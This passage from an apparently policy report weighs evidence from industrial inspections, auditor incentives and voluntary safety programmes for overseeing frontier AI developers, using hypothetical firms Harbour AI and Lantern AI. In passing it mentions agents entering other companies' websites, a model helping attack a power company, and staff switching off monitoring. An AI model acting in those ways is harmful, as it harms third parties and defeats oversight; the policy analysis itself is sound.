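The same four researchers ran a second experiment with the Gujarat regulator alongside the first. The regulator doubled its own inspections at a random group of plants, but had to choose the timing and place of the extra visits by lottery instead of using its judgment. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly.

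In a 2014 working paper, an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues found that these plants were more than twice as likely as others to be inspected and cited for a violation. But the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, the plants at about five times the legal limit. They estimated that an average inspection of the more frequently inspected plants cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary inspection, because ordinary inspections more often caught the extreme polluters.

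If 5 of 100 plants are extreme polluters, ten random inspections have only about a 42% chance of finding even one. An official who knows the area might use the same ten inspections on the plants with the worst records and find three or four. Duflo and colleagues found that officials in Gujarat concentrated their inspections in this way. Half the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. In the researchers' simulations, inspections that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

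The threefold figure comes from simulations based on a model of how officials and plants behave, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra inspections did little. Discretion worked better than a lottery, but the researchers also found that officials had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would help them use their discretion more effectively and reduce emissions further.

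This result doesn't contradict the one from California. Levine and colleagues compared workplaces chosen for inspection with those that were not, while the Gujarat experiment added random visits to a system that already sent inspectors to the worst plants. The hazards also differed, because most workplaces have some preventable injuries, whereas much of Gujarat's excess pollution came from a few plants. A regulator can combine the two approaches by selecting dangerous sites first. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a later trial by Levine, Johnson and Toffel of a federal programme that does this. The programme concentrates on workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average.

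Officials don't need a lottery to decide which of five frontier AI companies to inspect, because they could inspect all of them. They would still have to choose what to examine inside each one. An inspector could visit Harbour AI ten times, read ten training manuals and still miss the one project in which staff have switched off the monitoring. Doubling the visits would help little if the inspector had no information about where the danger was.

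### Publicity as a penalty

In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers that broke its rules. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* reports that the policy covered cases with penalties of at least $40,000 and that OSHA sent the releases to local media and trade publications.

This cut-off created a natural experiment. Suppose one warehouse is fined $39,500 and another $40,500 for about equally serious violations, but only the second gets a press release. A researcher can compare other warehouses near the first with other warehouses near the second. If those near the second become safer, publicity is the likely reason. The method would fail if officials routinely raised penalties above the cut-off for employers they especially wanted to shame, because the two groups would then no longer be alike.

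In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this comparison and found that other facilities complied substantially better and had fewer injuries after a press release. The sample contained 150,000 inspections, according to Benevit's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?* Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

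Johnson's evidence suggests that employers wanted to avoid costly reactions from workers. That matters for AI because frontier developers compete hard for engineers, who can easily find work elsewhere. But the American Economic Association's article on the study raises the concern that publicity may have less effect where unions are weak or local newspapers are struggling. It also quotes Johnson's suggestion that social media might partly replace them.

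The figure of 210 inspections doesn't apply to AI, because journalists already cover frontier developers closely. Every laboratory knew about the Hugging Face attack within days of its disclosure, so an official press release would have added little. Publicity would probably have more effect when it reveals failures that outsiders would otherwise never hear about, such as a skipped test or a safeguard that staff switched off to meet a deadline.

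California's SB 53 loses much of this effect because it keeps developers' incident reports confidential and the state's yearly summary anonymous. Neither Lantern AI nor Harbour's engineers at other sites will learn from the summary that Harbour had an accident. But secrecy has an advantage, because SB 53 relies on companies to report their own incidents. OSHA's inspectors found violations themselves, so a facility could not avoid a press release by staying silent. If California published every report under the company's name, Harbour would have more reason to prevent accidents, but also more reason to decide that an accident didn't meet the definition of an incident.

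Officials could publicize what inspectors or auditors discover but keep prompt voluntary reports confidential. A developer that promptly reported an accident would then avoid publicity, while one that hid it would risk having it discovered and publicized. This works only if inspectors have a real chance of finding what a company hides.

### What managers say they would do

The studies so far measured injuries, pollution and violations. Surveys are cheaper and can cover rules that don't exist yet, but they record intentions rather than actions. In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (2019), Lee, Larsen and colleagues combined a survey with random assignment. In August 2019 they recruited American managers online from firms with at least 50 employees in health care, transport and retail, and kept 1,245 responses. About three quarters of the managers worked at firms that already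 used machine learning.

Every manager read a short text about the spread of AI. For one group, it continued with general concerns such as safety, privacy and bias, but didn't mention regulation. Each of the other four groups read about a different kind of law:

| What managers read about | Change in the number of business processes in which they planned to use AI (average 3.4) | Rated importance of safety |
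|---|---|---|
| A proposed general law on AI | Down 0.55 | Higher |
| The agency that regulates their industry | No clear change | Higher |
| Existing law, such as negligence and civil rights law | Down 0.62 | Higher |
| California's privacy law | Down 0.44 | Higher |

Reading about the proposed general law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, reduced managers' planned use of AI by about 16%. The bill would have made firms disclose how their AI systems worked and what effects they had. Small firms, with revenue below $10 million, accounted for most of the reduction in planned use across the four groups. The journal version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), concentrates on ethical concerns and planned use. Larsen, in *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, describes the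 result as a trade-off in which managers care more about safety and related issues but intend to use less AI.

Managers who read about existing law reduced their planned use of AI at least as much as those who read about a new law, even though their legal duties had not changed. Lee and colleagues therefore measured the effect of drawing managers' attention to the law, which may differ from the effect of changing it. Frontier developers have little need of such a reminder because their lawyers already know the law.

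The industry group is also hard to interpret as a test of stricter rules. Managers in transport read that their regulator wanted to remove unnecessary barriers to innovation, while those in health care read that theirs planned to approve AI products before sale. The group's average therefore mixes responses to the prospect of lighter and tighter regulation.

Lee and colleagues asked managers to divide an AI budget among research, hiring, training, outside software, computing and strategy, but did not ask about spending on safety. Managers who read about the general law put 3 percentage points more of the budget into strategy, which averaged about 15% across the whole sample, and less into training staff. The extra strategy money could pay for safety planning or for finding ways around the law.

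Even the higher safety ratings are weak evidence about conduct. The survey took about seven minutes, the answers had no consequences for the managers, and the researchers didn't check what the firms did afterwards. Statements and conduct can differ greatly when nobody checks. In Gujarat, researchers relying on the auditors' reports would have wrongly concluded that nearly every plant met the limit for airborne particles.

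The managers also worked for firms that mostly use AI, whereas federal safety standards are aimed at the firms that make it. A retailer that fears regulation can buy less software, but the equivalent for OpenAI, delaying or canceling a model, would cost far more.

Frontier developers' own staff know more about such decisions, but what they are asked matters as much as who they are. Staff who are asked whether a licensing law would make their employer more careful may just give their political opinion. If they are asked whether their team finished its planned tests before the last release, someone could check the answer. The Future of Life Institute's company survey produced one such fact, OpenAI's admission about when its outside testers had finished. The July 2026 letter about competitive pressure is less useful here. Senior staff signed it because they agreed with it, so it doesn't show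 how many of their colleagues do.

### The accord's auditor

The outside audit in the White House accord has more in common with Gujarat's old rules than with the new ones.

| Feature | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed price | The developer |
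| Who checks the auditor's work | The regulator, rarely | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings | Nobody named |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year | None stated |
| Who receives the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | Independent directors; nobody else named |

A developer's choice of auditor can weaken an audit even if everyone is honest. Suppose Harbour interviews two firms. The first wants three months of access and $5 million, and would run the model against the replica networks again. The second would read the test records and talk to staff for $1 million. Harbour could reasonably claim that either audit meets the accord. The second is cheaper and less likely to find a problem. If Harbour and its rivals all choose firms like the second, the first will have to offer a lighter audit next year or leave the market.

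AI developers and their auditors may behave better than those in Gujarat did. The signatories can easily afford a proper audit, and a well-known auditor would have more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in markets with few auditors, but say recent American experience suggests it isn't enough without oversight. A developer that expects lawsuits may also want an auditor whose findings a judge would believe.

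Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI than for pollution. Any certified Gujarati auditor could take a water sample, but few firms can test whether a frontier model will break into a network. Random assignment could give Harbour an auditor that doesn't understand its systems. The six signatories could reduce this risk by paying into a common fund and letting an outsider assign auditors from a short list of qualified firms. Assignments would probably need to last several years, because each auditor would spend months learning how its client works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason.

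Repeat checks would be easier to copy. Suppose Harbour's auditor reports results for all twenty replica networks but made up the results for five. If a second team repeats the tests on four networks chosen at random, it has a 72% chance of picking at least one with a made-up result. A single mismatch wouldn't prove dishonesty, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, just as a plant's pollution varies from day to day. It would be much more suspicious if there were several mismatches and the auditor's results always made Harbour look safer.

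Such checks can show whether the auditor reported the tests accurately, but not whether Harbour chose the right ones. Gujarat's engineers could compare each reading with a legal limit, but there is no agreed limit for the chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe. An accuracy bonus would have the same weakness, because it would reward auditors for reporting what they could measure and might discourage them from spending time on dangers that can't be measured.

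Better auditors may also have little effect if nobody acts on their findings. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because the reports went to a regulator that could cut off their electricity. The accord sends reports to the company's own directors, so an honest report would change conduct only if the directors acted on it or the findings somehow reached customers, courts or officials. H.R. 9925 would send a licensed verifier's findings to officials too, though the largest developers would still choose and pay their verifiers. The bill's threat to revoke a verifier's licence would need to be backed by regular checks, since many of Gujarat's auditors filed false reports despite the risk of losing their certificates.

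### A handful of developers and rare disasters

These studies could detect effects because they covered hundreds of firms and measured outcomes that happen often. Suppose six developers each have ten reportable security incidents a year, and officials inspect three of the developers, chosen at random. If inspections cut incidents by 9%, the three inspected developers would average about 27 incidents a year in total, and the other three about 30. Chance alone would often produce a larger difference. Officials would need about 60 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of evidence, even if the developers were otherwise identical and no incident made another more likely.

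Catastrophes are even harder to study, because a year would usually pass without one whether or not a rule worked. Researchers therefore have to measure more frequent events, such as skipped tests or break-ins that cause little damage. A developer could improve on those measures without reducing its greatest danger. For example, Harbour could stop its agents from entering other companies' websites and still leave its model's weights poorly protected.

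The companies also affect one another. If officials inspected only Harbour and the inspections delayed its next model, Lantern might feel less pressure and test more thoroughly, or it might rush to take the lead. Either way, Lantern's behaviour would no longer be a reliable guide to what Harbour would have done without inspections. Gujarat's plants influenced one another much less, because a textile factory doesn't usually shut down its water treatment to win a race against its neighbour.

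The finding about auditors probably carries over best, because it depends more on the auditors' incentives than on the number of companies they audit. Officials could check it with a few developers by randomizing tests instead of companies. They could tell auditors in advance that any test in one randomly chosen group might be repeated, say nothing about a second group, and then repeat tests from both. Duflo and colleagues did something similar when they sent engineers to plants whose auditors weren't expecting them. If auditors falsified 29% of results in one group and 5% in the other, as in Gujarat, 100 tests in each would be enough to reveal the difference, unless the same few people decided all the results together.

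## Studies of voluntary safety programmes in other industries

The Gujarat experiments tested single features of a rule, while older industries have run whole programmes of voluntary safety promises, some for decades. Researchers have tried to determine whether members of these programmes behaved better than they would have otherwise. The results range from programmes that brought no improvement to one that transformed an industry.

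### Responsible Care

American chemical companies started Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless firms hurt the reputations of careful ones. The industry's trade association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the country's chemicals, made the programme a condition of membership.

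Members adopted six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The codes listed what a company had to set up but included no performance targets. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. This was partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another, a limit that also applies to the signatories of the White House accord.

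Comparing members with other companies can mislead, because companies chose whether to join. Suppose two plants each release 100 tonnes of a toxic chemical a year. The first plant's owner already intends to cut this to 70 because of pressure from its state, and joins because the programme will cost it little extra. The second plant's owner intends to cut to 90 and stays out. The programme has changed nothing, yet a simple comparison would suggest that it cut annual releases by 20 tonnes. If companies instead join because they are struggling to reduce pollution and hope to learn from other members, the comparison would understate the programme's effect.

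In King and Lenox's simpler comparison, members cut pollution more slowly than non-members. A second analysis, which removed fixed differences between companies, found no clear effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that the second result is hard to interpret because it depended on the few plants that switched between member and non-member owners, and on unreliable output figures. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

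Because companies choose whether to join, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for something that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on the plant they were studying. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure doesn't directly clean up Dow's plant in Louisiana. If membership reduces pollution, plants like the one in Louisiana should become cleaner when their owners join for such reasons. The method fails if Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and copies it elsewhere, so the researchers ran statistical checks for this.

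Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's working paper, which covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that Responsible Care members' plants did not reduce pollution relative to similar plants, after allowing for differences between plants and for the choice to join. Some calculations put members' toxicity-weighted air pollution 7–9% higher. Without those adjustments, members' plants appeared to do better. Their toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% a year at other plants, which amounts to falls of about 71% and 23% over the ten years. The published version of the paper, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), extends the sample to 3,278 plants. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list it among the studies that found the programme counterproductive.

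King and Lenox suggest how a safety programme could make things worse. When every company can display the same badge, outsiders find it harder to pick out the worst performers and put pressure on them. A member can also cite the programme in court as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention that Givel used previously confidential association documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. This would fit the theory of regulatory threat, but a company that only wants to avoid a law just has to reassure legislators, which may cost much less than reducing pollution.

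The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same period and found that membership improved their accident record. One plausible reason is that an explosion wrecks the owner's equipment and injures its own workers, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from air pollution, so good advice may be enough to get companies to prevent accidents. If that carries over to AI, voluntary cooperation should help more with protecting model weights, which are a developer's most valuable property, than with stopping customers from using a model to harm others.

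In 2005 the association began requiring every member to obtain independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The poor pollution results predate this change, so they are evidence about promises that nobody outside the company checked. Certification stopped members from grading themselves, but it could not supply the missing target, because a certifier could confirm that a company had a waste-reduction programme without confirming that it had reduced waste by any particular amount. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise. He has an obvious interest in that verdict, and it is not a measurement of pollution.

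### The 33/50 programme

In 1991, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by the end of 1992 and by 50% by the end of 1995, according to *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. These were goals for the programme as a whole. A company that joined was expected to promise some reduction, but it chose the amount and faced no penalty for missing it. The main check was a public register to which companies report their own releases every year.

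The EPA calculated that releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of target. But the agency measured from 1988, three years before the programme began. Suppose a company released 100 tonnes in 1988, 80 in 1991, when it joined, and 50 in 1994. The total reduction is 50 tonnes, but at most 30 of those can be due to joining. If similar companies that stayed out went from 80 to 55 tonnes over the same three years, joining would explain only 5 tonnes of the company's reduction.

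Researchers disagree about how much of the real reduction the programme caused. Khanna and Damon (1999) found that participants reduced their releases by more than non-participants, and Vidovic and colleagues also count Bi and Khanna's *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA’s Voluntary 33/50 Program* (2012) among the favourable studies. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) looked at individual plants instead of company totals, since a company could join without involving all its plants. Within a company, the more polluting plants were more likely to take part. Their releases fell between 1991 and 1995, but Vidovic and Khanna concluded that participation had not caused the fall. On either view, the programme reduced releases by less than the headline figure.

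Comparisons of participants with non-participants can also miss a real effect. If companies expect the EPA to regulate everyone unless releases fall, those outside the programme also have a reason to make cuts. Both groups might then improve equally, and a researcher would find no difference between them even though fear of regulation had led both to cut releases. A study comparing signatories of the White House accord with other AI developers could miss an effect for the same reason.

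### The nuclear operators' institute

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 threatened every company that ran a nuclear plant, including those with good safety records. Later that year the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes an extraordinary transformation of safety standards and management at American plants after the accident, and considers the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The title refers to the risk that one company's accident could put the others out of business.

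The institute writes standards for running a plant and sends teams to review every plant every few years. The teams include staff from other operators, who know what a well-run control room looks like, so they are hard to mislead. They grade the plant, and its chief executive has to face the heads of the other companies with the result. A bad grade can also cost the operator money, because the operators' mutual insurer takes the institute's evaluations into account.

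Operators also have reason to fear the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses every plant and can shut one down. King and Lenox record that the institute twice chose to show the commission its assessment of a member. The commission could then inspect the plant, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. The institute normally keeps its findings private, which probably encourages staff to speak frankly to reviewers. But an operator that ignores those findings knows that the institute can give them to the commission.

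This is the most encouraging of the four programmes, but the evidence for its effect is the least rigorous. Rees wrote a history of the industry, with no comparison group. All the American operators belonged to the institute, and the commission tightened its own supervision after the same accident, so it is difficult to say how much of the improvement came from each. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that nearly all the firms in a concentrated industry typically join such a programme at about the same time, which hides its effect. Frontier AI is even more concentrated. (The next section takes up nuclear plant sales, which allow a better comparison on a different question.)

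### The carmakers' braking pledge

In 2016, twenty carmakers promised to fit automatic emergency braking to at least 95% of the light vehicles they made for the American market in the year from September 2022. The system applies the brakes when the driver fails to react to an imminent crash. The companies reported their figures annually, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published each company's results.

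IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) counted ten companies that had already met the pledge's target and five that still fitted automatic emergency braking to fewer than half their vehicles. Stellantis, the maker of Jeep and Chrysler, increased its share from 43% to more than 95% in one year, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Kia, Maserati and Porsche met the target in the final year, and IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) confirmed that all twenty companies had fulfilled the pledge.

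No company faced a fine for missing the target. But anyone could count the cars fitted with the brakes, the yearly list would name companies that fell behind, and a company could sell the brakes to its customers as an improvement. The companies that finished early might well have fitted them without a pledge. The deadline seems more likely to explain the late jumps, although a carmaker may also have been waiting to redesign its models. Because almost every large carmaker took part, researchers again have no obvious comparison group.

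AP's *Fifteen automakers reach automatic braking goals this year* reports that, to satisfy the pledge, a system only had to slow the car by at least 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph. In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a far more demanding rule. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with another vehicle is imminent. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so stopping from 62 mph requires removing nearly ten times as much energy as slowing from 25 mph to 15.

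NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, reports that the agency estimated the cost at $354 million a year and the net benefits at $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes. The carmakers' trade association considers the 62 mph requirement unrealistic. It sued in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

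Large carmakers currently have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving them until 1 September 2031, and smaller ones until a year after that. The extension is still only a proposal, though the headline of FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* presents it as settled. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that preliminary tests of 2025 models showed problems at high speeds and in low light, and that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency worried that carmakers might have to stop selling some vehicles because they couldn't certify them in time.

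The pledge was much faster than the rule. It put basic braking systems in nearly every new car within about seven years, whereas Congress ordered the rule in November 2021 and carmakers may not have to comply until almost ten years later. But the pledge gave companies no reason to build better systems, because its target measured only how many cars had one. A company could reach 95% without improving how well the system worked at motorway speeds or at night. AI audits could have the same problem if success means only that every developer has hired an auditor.

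### When companies carry out their promises

The four programmes differ in too many ways to show what government surveillance adds by itself. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied this directly among American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Plants that had promised to police their own compliance were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions.

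Regulators usually watch the plants they distrust most, which would probably weaken the apparent benefit of surveillance, not create it.

The finding about threats complicates the theory that companies restrain themselves to avoid a law. An official who threatens a company may get a promise quickly, but a company that signs under pressure may put less effort into keeping it. Surveillance, by contrast, continues after the company signs. Surveillance of competitors also matters, perhaps because managers are more willing to pay for precautions when they expect their rivals to do the same.

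Short and Toffel also found that plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Self-regulation therefore helped least at the plants that most needed to improve, and the researchers concluded that it could not replace ordinary enforcement. A programme can look successful because its best members do well, even if the member most likely to cause a disaster ignores it.

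### The AI accord compared with the four programmes

In an account for the Tuck School, King identifies three features of effective programmes: outside pressure, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for revising the rules. The four programmes suggest two more, a target that outsiders can measure and some private benefit for participants that meet it.

| Programme | Target | Who checks | Cost of falling short | Result | Source |
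|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Adopt management practices | The company itself | None in practice | Fewer accidents; no reduction in pollution and possibly an increase | Gamper-Rabindran and Finger; Finger and Gamper-Rabindran |
| 33/50 | Halve total releases; each company chooses its own cut | The public, using companies' reports | Possible bad publicity | Disputed, but smaller than the headline | Vidovic and Khanna; Vidovic and colleagues |
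| Nuclear operators' institute | Meet standards for running a plant | Visiting reviewers | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, possible federal action | Large improvement, but no comparison group | Rees |
| Braking pledge | Fit the system to 95% of vehicles | IIHS, using carmakers' reports | Bad publicity | All twenty met it, at a modest standard | IIHS |

The White House accord has no measurable safety target. Its central promise of "robust" controls resembles the management practices in Responsible Care more than the carmakers' 95% target. The dates agreed in December are firmer, but meeting them only shows that a company has an auditor and a team. Signatories could set a measurable target without agreeing on how safe a model must be. For example, they could promise to have an outsider repeat a tenth of the safety tests before every major release, and publish the share of releases for which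 this happened.

The accord includes outside checks from the start, while Responsible Care took 16 years to require them. But a developer's auditor works for the company it reviews, whereas the nuclear operators' institute answers to the whole industry. The self-regulatory organization that Clayton has considered could fill this gap if it employed its own reviewers, who would also see inside several developers and could tell which one was falling behind.

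The accord sets no penalties, has no procedure for expelling a company and states no role for insurers. An insurer could put some pressure on Harbour AI by charging it $20 million a year for liability cover after a good review and $35 million after a bad one. Harbour would then save $15 million a year by fixing the problems, even if the press never learned of them. But an AI insurer would have very few developers to compare and little experience of large claims, while nuclear insurers can compare reviews of dozens of plants.

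Government pressure on frontier developers is irregular. Federal officials have shown that they can take a model off the market, and the FTC can demand documents, but no agency routinely inspects all developers the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects nuclear plants. Short and Toffel's results suggest that regular surveillance of every company would strengthen the accord more than an occasional threat against one. But at the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

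AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' interest in one another's safety. After the Hugging Face attack, officials and legislators questioned the whole industry, not only OpenAI. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that such codes emerged in industries that the public and government saw as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe, which suggests that a bad reputation can bring companies together. But nuclear operators in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they didn't lose customers by helping a neighbour fix its reactor. If Harbour tells Lantern AI how to fix a flaw that is delaying Lantern's next model, Harbour may lose sales.

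Signatories also benefit from the accord before doing anything. The day after the signing, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that it "should give people more confidence" in the technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). He may be right about the controls, but Meta gets the same credit for signing as Anthropic, although outside experts had graded their safety practices very differently that summer. King and Lenox warned that a shared label hides such differences, and said the remedy is informed outsiders who can still tell the members apart.

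The signatories could use their regular meetings to revise the rules. Chemical companies used similar meetings to share methods and embarrass laggards in front of their peers. AI developers could do the same within the limits of antitrust law, but someone would have to bring each company's audit results to the meeting, and the accord doesn't require that.

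## Studies of industries where safety rules were loosened or tightened

People who want lighter AI rules point to the airlines, which had fewer accidents after Congress lifted controls on fares and routes in 1978. People who want stricter rules point to the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed after federal officials had left much of the safety checking to Boeing. Both accounts are accurate, but only the Boeing case involved a change in safety oversight.

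### Four meanings of deregulation

A government can remove market controls, such as limits on prices or on who may enter an industry, without changing the safety rules. It can weaken the safety rules, or keep them but enforce them less, with fewer inspections or smaller fines. It can also delegate, letting the firm's own staff, or someone the firm pays, judge whether the firm has met the rules.

Suppose a law requires Harbour AI to test each model on twenty replica networks before release. Requiring only ten networks would weaken the rule, and closing the office that checks the test records would weaken enforcement. Letting Harbour's engineers certify on the government's behalf that the model passed would be delegation. None of these changes affects what Harbour may charge. Federal officials have never set frontier developers' prices, so studies of market controls are only indirectly relevant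 to AI policy.

### Airlines after 1978

Until 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress ended those controls but left the Federal Aviation Administration in charge of safety. Critics feared that airlines competing on price would skimp on maintenance and training.

In *Fear of Flying?*, a review of the evidence, Rose (1991) found that accidents per million departures were 54% lower in the ten years after airline deregulation than in the ten years before. Every airline lost its protection from competition at once, so there was no comparison group, and flying had been getting safer for decades. A steady improvement of about 7.5% a year would by itself produce a 54% drop. Accident rates after 1978 stayed close to the 1955–77 trend, which suggests that deregulation made little difference to safety. Rates were slightly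 above the trend from 1987 to 1990, but four years are too few to tell whether that was chance.

Research that Rose reviews found that accidents starting with equipment failure fell by 71%, more than accidents in general. If airlines had skimped on maintenance, equipment failures should have caused a growing share of accidents. A separate study of 42 jet engines found that airlines waited longer between workshop visits, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. Less frequent maintenance apparently did not reduce safety, and less frequent testing of an AI model need not reduce it either if the tests are better.

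From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of death was about one in 870,000 flights on the new jet airlines and one in 11.8 million on the established ones. The risk on the new airlines was almost fourteen times as high, but that comparison is based on only three fatal accidents at the new airlines.

Deregulation also lowered fares, which persuaded some people to fly instead of drive. By one estimate, this prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose thinks that is implausibly high, but calculates that even a fifth of the effect would save more than 300 lives a year, which is more than the number of people who died on U.S. airlines in any of the preceding ten years. A strict AI rule could reduce safety if it drove customers to a less careful developer that the rule didn't cover.

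### Profits and accidents

People who feared that competition would harm safety assumed that airlines with less money take less care. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this with 35 airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating profit margin the year before, because an accident can reduce profits. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

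The link between profits and safety was stronger when she compared each airline only with itself in better and worse years, so it wasn't simply a result of good managers running airlines that were both safe and profitable. The link also seemed strongest at smaller airlines and wasn't clear at the largest. The accident data were too sparse to confirm this difference, but reports of less serious incidents in 1981–86 showed it clearly.

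Rose offers several possible reasons, including closer FAA supervision of the largest airlines and their easier access to money. She suggests that the FAA could use the finding to decide where to send inspectors. H.R. 9925 would concentrate supervision on the largest AI developers, so Harbour would need a licensed verifier and Lantern AI would not. If AI developers resemble airlines, Lantern is more likely than Harbour to cut its testing after a bad year. Harbour may still deserve more scrutiny because its models are more capable, but officials would have reason to watch Lantern's finances too.

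A later study by Madsen complicates this. His university, BYU, reports that he examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found accidents most likely when profits were close to target. Each 10% deviation from the target, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. If the same pattern applied to Lantern, the risk would be greatest in a quarter when delaying a release would make it narrowly miss its sales target.

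### Nuclear plants with something to lose

Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold 48 of the 103 American nuclear reactors to companies that sell electricity in competitive markets. The rest stayed with utilities whose prices state regulators controlled, which gives researchers a comparison group that they lacked when studying airlines. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervised both groups.

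Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not, and found that safety improved after the sales. In her summary of the work, she lists fewer fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions, and lower radiation exposure for workers. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Safety improved even though the sold plants were generating substantially more electricity, which might have been expected to increase the risk of problems.

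Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the data on unplanned shutdowns. After they corrected what they regarded as errors in the data and method, the improvement was much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*. The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither reports that the sales made it worse.

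Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe plant loses money when it has to shut down. Suppose a reactor sells 24,000 megawatt-hours a day at $40 each, and shutting down saves $15 per megawatt-hour in operating costs. Each day of a shutdown then costs the owner $600,000, so a 60-day shutdown costs $36 million before any repairs. A utility whose prices are set to cover its costs may be able to pass much of that loss on to its customers, so it has less reason to prevent the shutdown.

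This result depends on someone being able to shut down the plant. Hausman warns that it might not hold if safety regulation became less strict, because the law limits owners' liability for a catastrophe and so leaves them with too little incentive to prevent one. She also warns that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs. From her data, she can estimate the most important risk, a major accident, only by assuming that it rises and falls with smaller events.

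Frontier developers already face strong competition, but they have only part of the incentive that nuclear owners have to prevent safety problems. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of Fable 5 sales when the government intervened in June 2026, and the risk of such a loss makes prevention worthwhile. But no federal agency regularly inspects models and suspends unsafe ones, so a developer may go on selling a model the day after it helps someone attack a power company.

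### Boeing's delegated checks

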